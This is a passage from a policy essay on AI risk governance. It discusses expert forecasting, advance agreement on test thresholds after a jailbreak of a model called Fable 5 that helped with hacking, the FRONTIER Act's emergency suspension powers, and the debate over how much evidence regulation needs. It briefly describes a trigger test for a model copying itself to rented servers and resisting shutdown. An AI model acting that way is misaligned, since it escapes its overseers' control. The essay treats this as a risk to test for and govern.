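**Near-term probabilities.** Structured expert judgement suits questions about a short period, such as how likely anyone is to use a jailbreak against a bank in the next few months. A test can show that the jailbreak helps with hacking, but not how likely such an attack is. The agency can score experts on seed questions about events in the same period, such as how long testers will take to break the next major model, and can later check the forecasts themselves. It should recruit people who defend banks and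 power grids as well as AI specialists, because the answer also depends on the defences.

Experts who disagree about whether people could lose control of much more capable AI can publish the questions whose answers would change their minds, and governments can decide in advance how to act on the answers. For example, a law might require a developer to stop expanding access to a model if two independent testers showed that it could copy itself to rented servers and keep running for a week despite attempts to shut it down. Like any trigger, the rule would need a deadline for the tests. Sceptics could accept such a rule without becoming more worried, since they expect the tests to find no such ability.

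An agreement to take precautions once a trigger is met is less attractive to people who think the first clear warning may come too late. They would want some precautions before then. No trigger can settle whether to take those early precautions, so an official would have to decide using a threshold for action and a range of risk estimates.

**Acceptable risk.** At the panel with Clare, Hiroki Hibuka, a former Japanese policymaker, argued that voters should debate how many deaths from self-driving cars they would tolerate. He added that even the choice of test is a policy question, because a car that is safe on a straight motorway may not be safe in a crowded city. The new classifier raises a similar but smaller question about how many harmless requests a company should block to prevent one dangerous answer. A government could commission a deliberative poll on this before any crisis and apply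 the results to many models.

**Narrow factual claims.** A science court might have helped with the claim that other models could do everything described in Amazon's report. The evidence already existed, and both sides had something to lose. Software security specialists from outside the AI industry could have judged the claim in a closed session and published a summary. They would have been much less useful in judging whether superhuman AI would be controllable, because the evidence needed to decide that does not exist.

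A red-team/blue-team review would suit a developer's risk report on an unreleased model, with one red team looking for understated dangers and another for overstated ones. This would complement red-teaming of the model itself, because a model can pass every test in a report that omits the most important test.

### The June case with a test agreed in advance

Most of the work would come before the release. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before the public gets it. Anthropic had already worked with American and British officials on testing Fable 5, so the parties had an opportunity to agree on thresholds. The rest of the timetable might look like this:

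| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 9 June | Anthropic and CAISI agree on a severity scale, a set of comparison models and a score that would justify suspension |
| 11 June | Amazon sends its report to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department states its concern in writing; Anthropic sends requests like those in the report to a weaker model |
| 13–16 June | CAISI, Anthropic and an outside tester repeat Amazon's work on Fable 5 and the comparison models |
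| 17 June | The parties list what they accept and what they still dispute |
| 18–19 June | If the result is close to the threshold, six to eight experts estimate the chance of serious misuse |
| 22 June | Lutnick decides and publishes his reasons, leaving secret evidence to a separate document for Congress |
| 22 July | Any restriction expires unless he renews it |

Four days of testing is probably enough. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that other models could match what Amazon's report showed. The temporary measure would be cruder than the classifier Anthropic eventually built, and would annoy many programmers for ten days.

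That temporary measure is cheap, so officials could justify it on much weaker evidence than they would need to suspend the model. Suppose a serious attack would cost $10 billion, and suspending the model for ten days would cost its users $100 million. If suspension would certainly prevent the attack, it is worth the cost when the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent. If diverting a single kind of request would work equally well and cost $5 million, it is worth doing when the chance is above 0.05 per cent.

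If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak would have scored low on the first two criteria, and Fable 5 would have stayed available. If Fable 5 had found serious flaws that the comparison models missed, Anthropic would have agreed in advance that this justified a suspension. The written statement of 12 June might have shown that officials were mainly worried about who was using Mythos 5. They could then have argued about vetting customers and left Fable 5 available.

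A government can't wait ten days if an attack is imminent, so it needs a power to act first, with limits that force it to produce evidence soon afterwards.

### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create such a power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

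Under the procedure described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. Lutnick published no such finding, basis, conditions or justification in June.

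On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would not have qualified under the bill. The bill sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and counts help with a cyberweapon only if it is not otherwise publicly available. But the bill limits only federal action taken on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a future secretary might still use export controls by citing foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did.

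The bill would also require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body with access to their unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Hadfield, who helped develop the idea, argues that the government should not rely on CAISI alone because nobody has yet invented adequate tests. She expects a market for verification to attract the money and talent needed to invent them.

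Verifiers could see companies' evidence and would add to the supply of experts, which would ease two of the main difficulties. But the developer would hire them, and a verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) bars the auditors who conduct a separate annual audit from having a financial stake in the developer or being paid according to the result, but it leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to later regulation. Some in the industry fear instead that audits will expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

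Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is risk management, and a private testing company has no better claim than anyone else to decide it. The official who writes the regulations could decide in advance how to weigh them, ideally after consulting the public. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for establishing this official's post in a single line of its definitions. An earlier draft, described in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have given the licensing to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for it.

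### International and European scientific bodies

The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations back it. Clare describes it as an attempt to do for AI what the IPCC's reports do for climate change. A science court or a deliberative poll should begin with a list of agreed facts, and the report is a good source for that list. It is too slow to use for deciding a dispute about a jailbreak, because it involves hundreds of reviewers and months of drafting.

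Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that the report gathers evidence but that no institution brings AI researchers together to work out what they agree on. He proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, take on this task and borrow methods from the IPCC. The IPCC debates its findings until it reaches agreement instead of voting, expresses uncertainty in standard phrases tied to numerical probabilities, and records other interpretations.

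The main difficulty with this plan is independence. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can handle this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. That may be optimistic, since AI companies care far more about a statement on whether to regulate them than about whether one paper is accepted.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members are to summarise the evidence every year without recommending policies. Bommasani wrote that the panel's exact function was unclear and that opposition from President Trump might endanger it. The panel could give countries without their own testing institutes a common source of facts, but it cannot force companies to hand over evidence.

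The European Union's scientific panel is closer to a regulator. Under the AI Act, its independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it. The panel is the best placed of these bodies to start a joint test. Agreeing on thresholds beforehand would still help, because an alert does not determine which result would count as dangerous.

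### How much evidence to demand before acting

Many people want AI regulation to meet a high standard of evidence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on advanced models, saying that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued the same year that governments should have strong evidence of risk before they commit to a far-reaching policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and consider estimates of the risk from human-level AI meaningless, because there are no past cases to check them against.

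The June controls illustrate what these critics fear. Officials removed a widely used product based on evidence they did not publish, and Anthropic says later tests found little to justify the removal. Those who lost access included defenders who used the model to find and repair flaws.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding more evidence can be a way to avoid acting. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and they find recent statements about AI hard to tell apart from such testimony. They say existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and that companies choose to disclose. They also found that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed links to businesses that regulation might affect. These undisclosed links are a good reason to read the 2024 essay carefully, but they do not make its argument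 wrong.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they do it. For the food agency, banning the preservative would be substantive regulation, while requiring a label or a safety study would be process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but think it is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

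The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that they did not say how regulators should bring these about. The remaining disagreement is partly about the burden on companies. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration negligible, which seems right for filling in a form but less so for giving outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets. They also acknowledge the fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later, but reply that this would happen only if the evidence were persuasive.

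A regulator can use both arguments by requiring stronger evidence for more restrictive measures. Requiring a company to report jailbreaks places little burden on it and needs little evidence. Diverting one kind of request for ten days needs somewhat more, and an open-ended worldwide suspension should need a great deal. Whoever demands better evidence should also have to say who will collect it and by what date, as governments must when they provisionally restrict imports under WTO law. Otherwise, a company that holds the evidence could block regulation indefinitely by withholding it.
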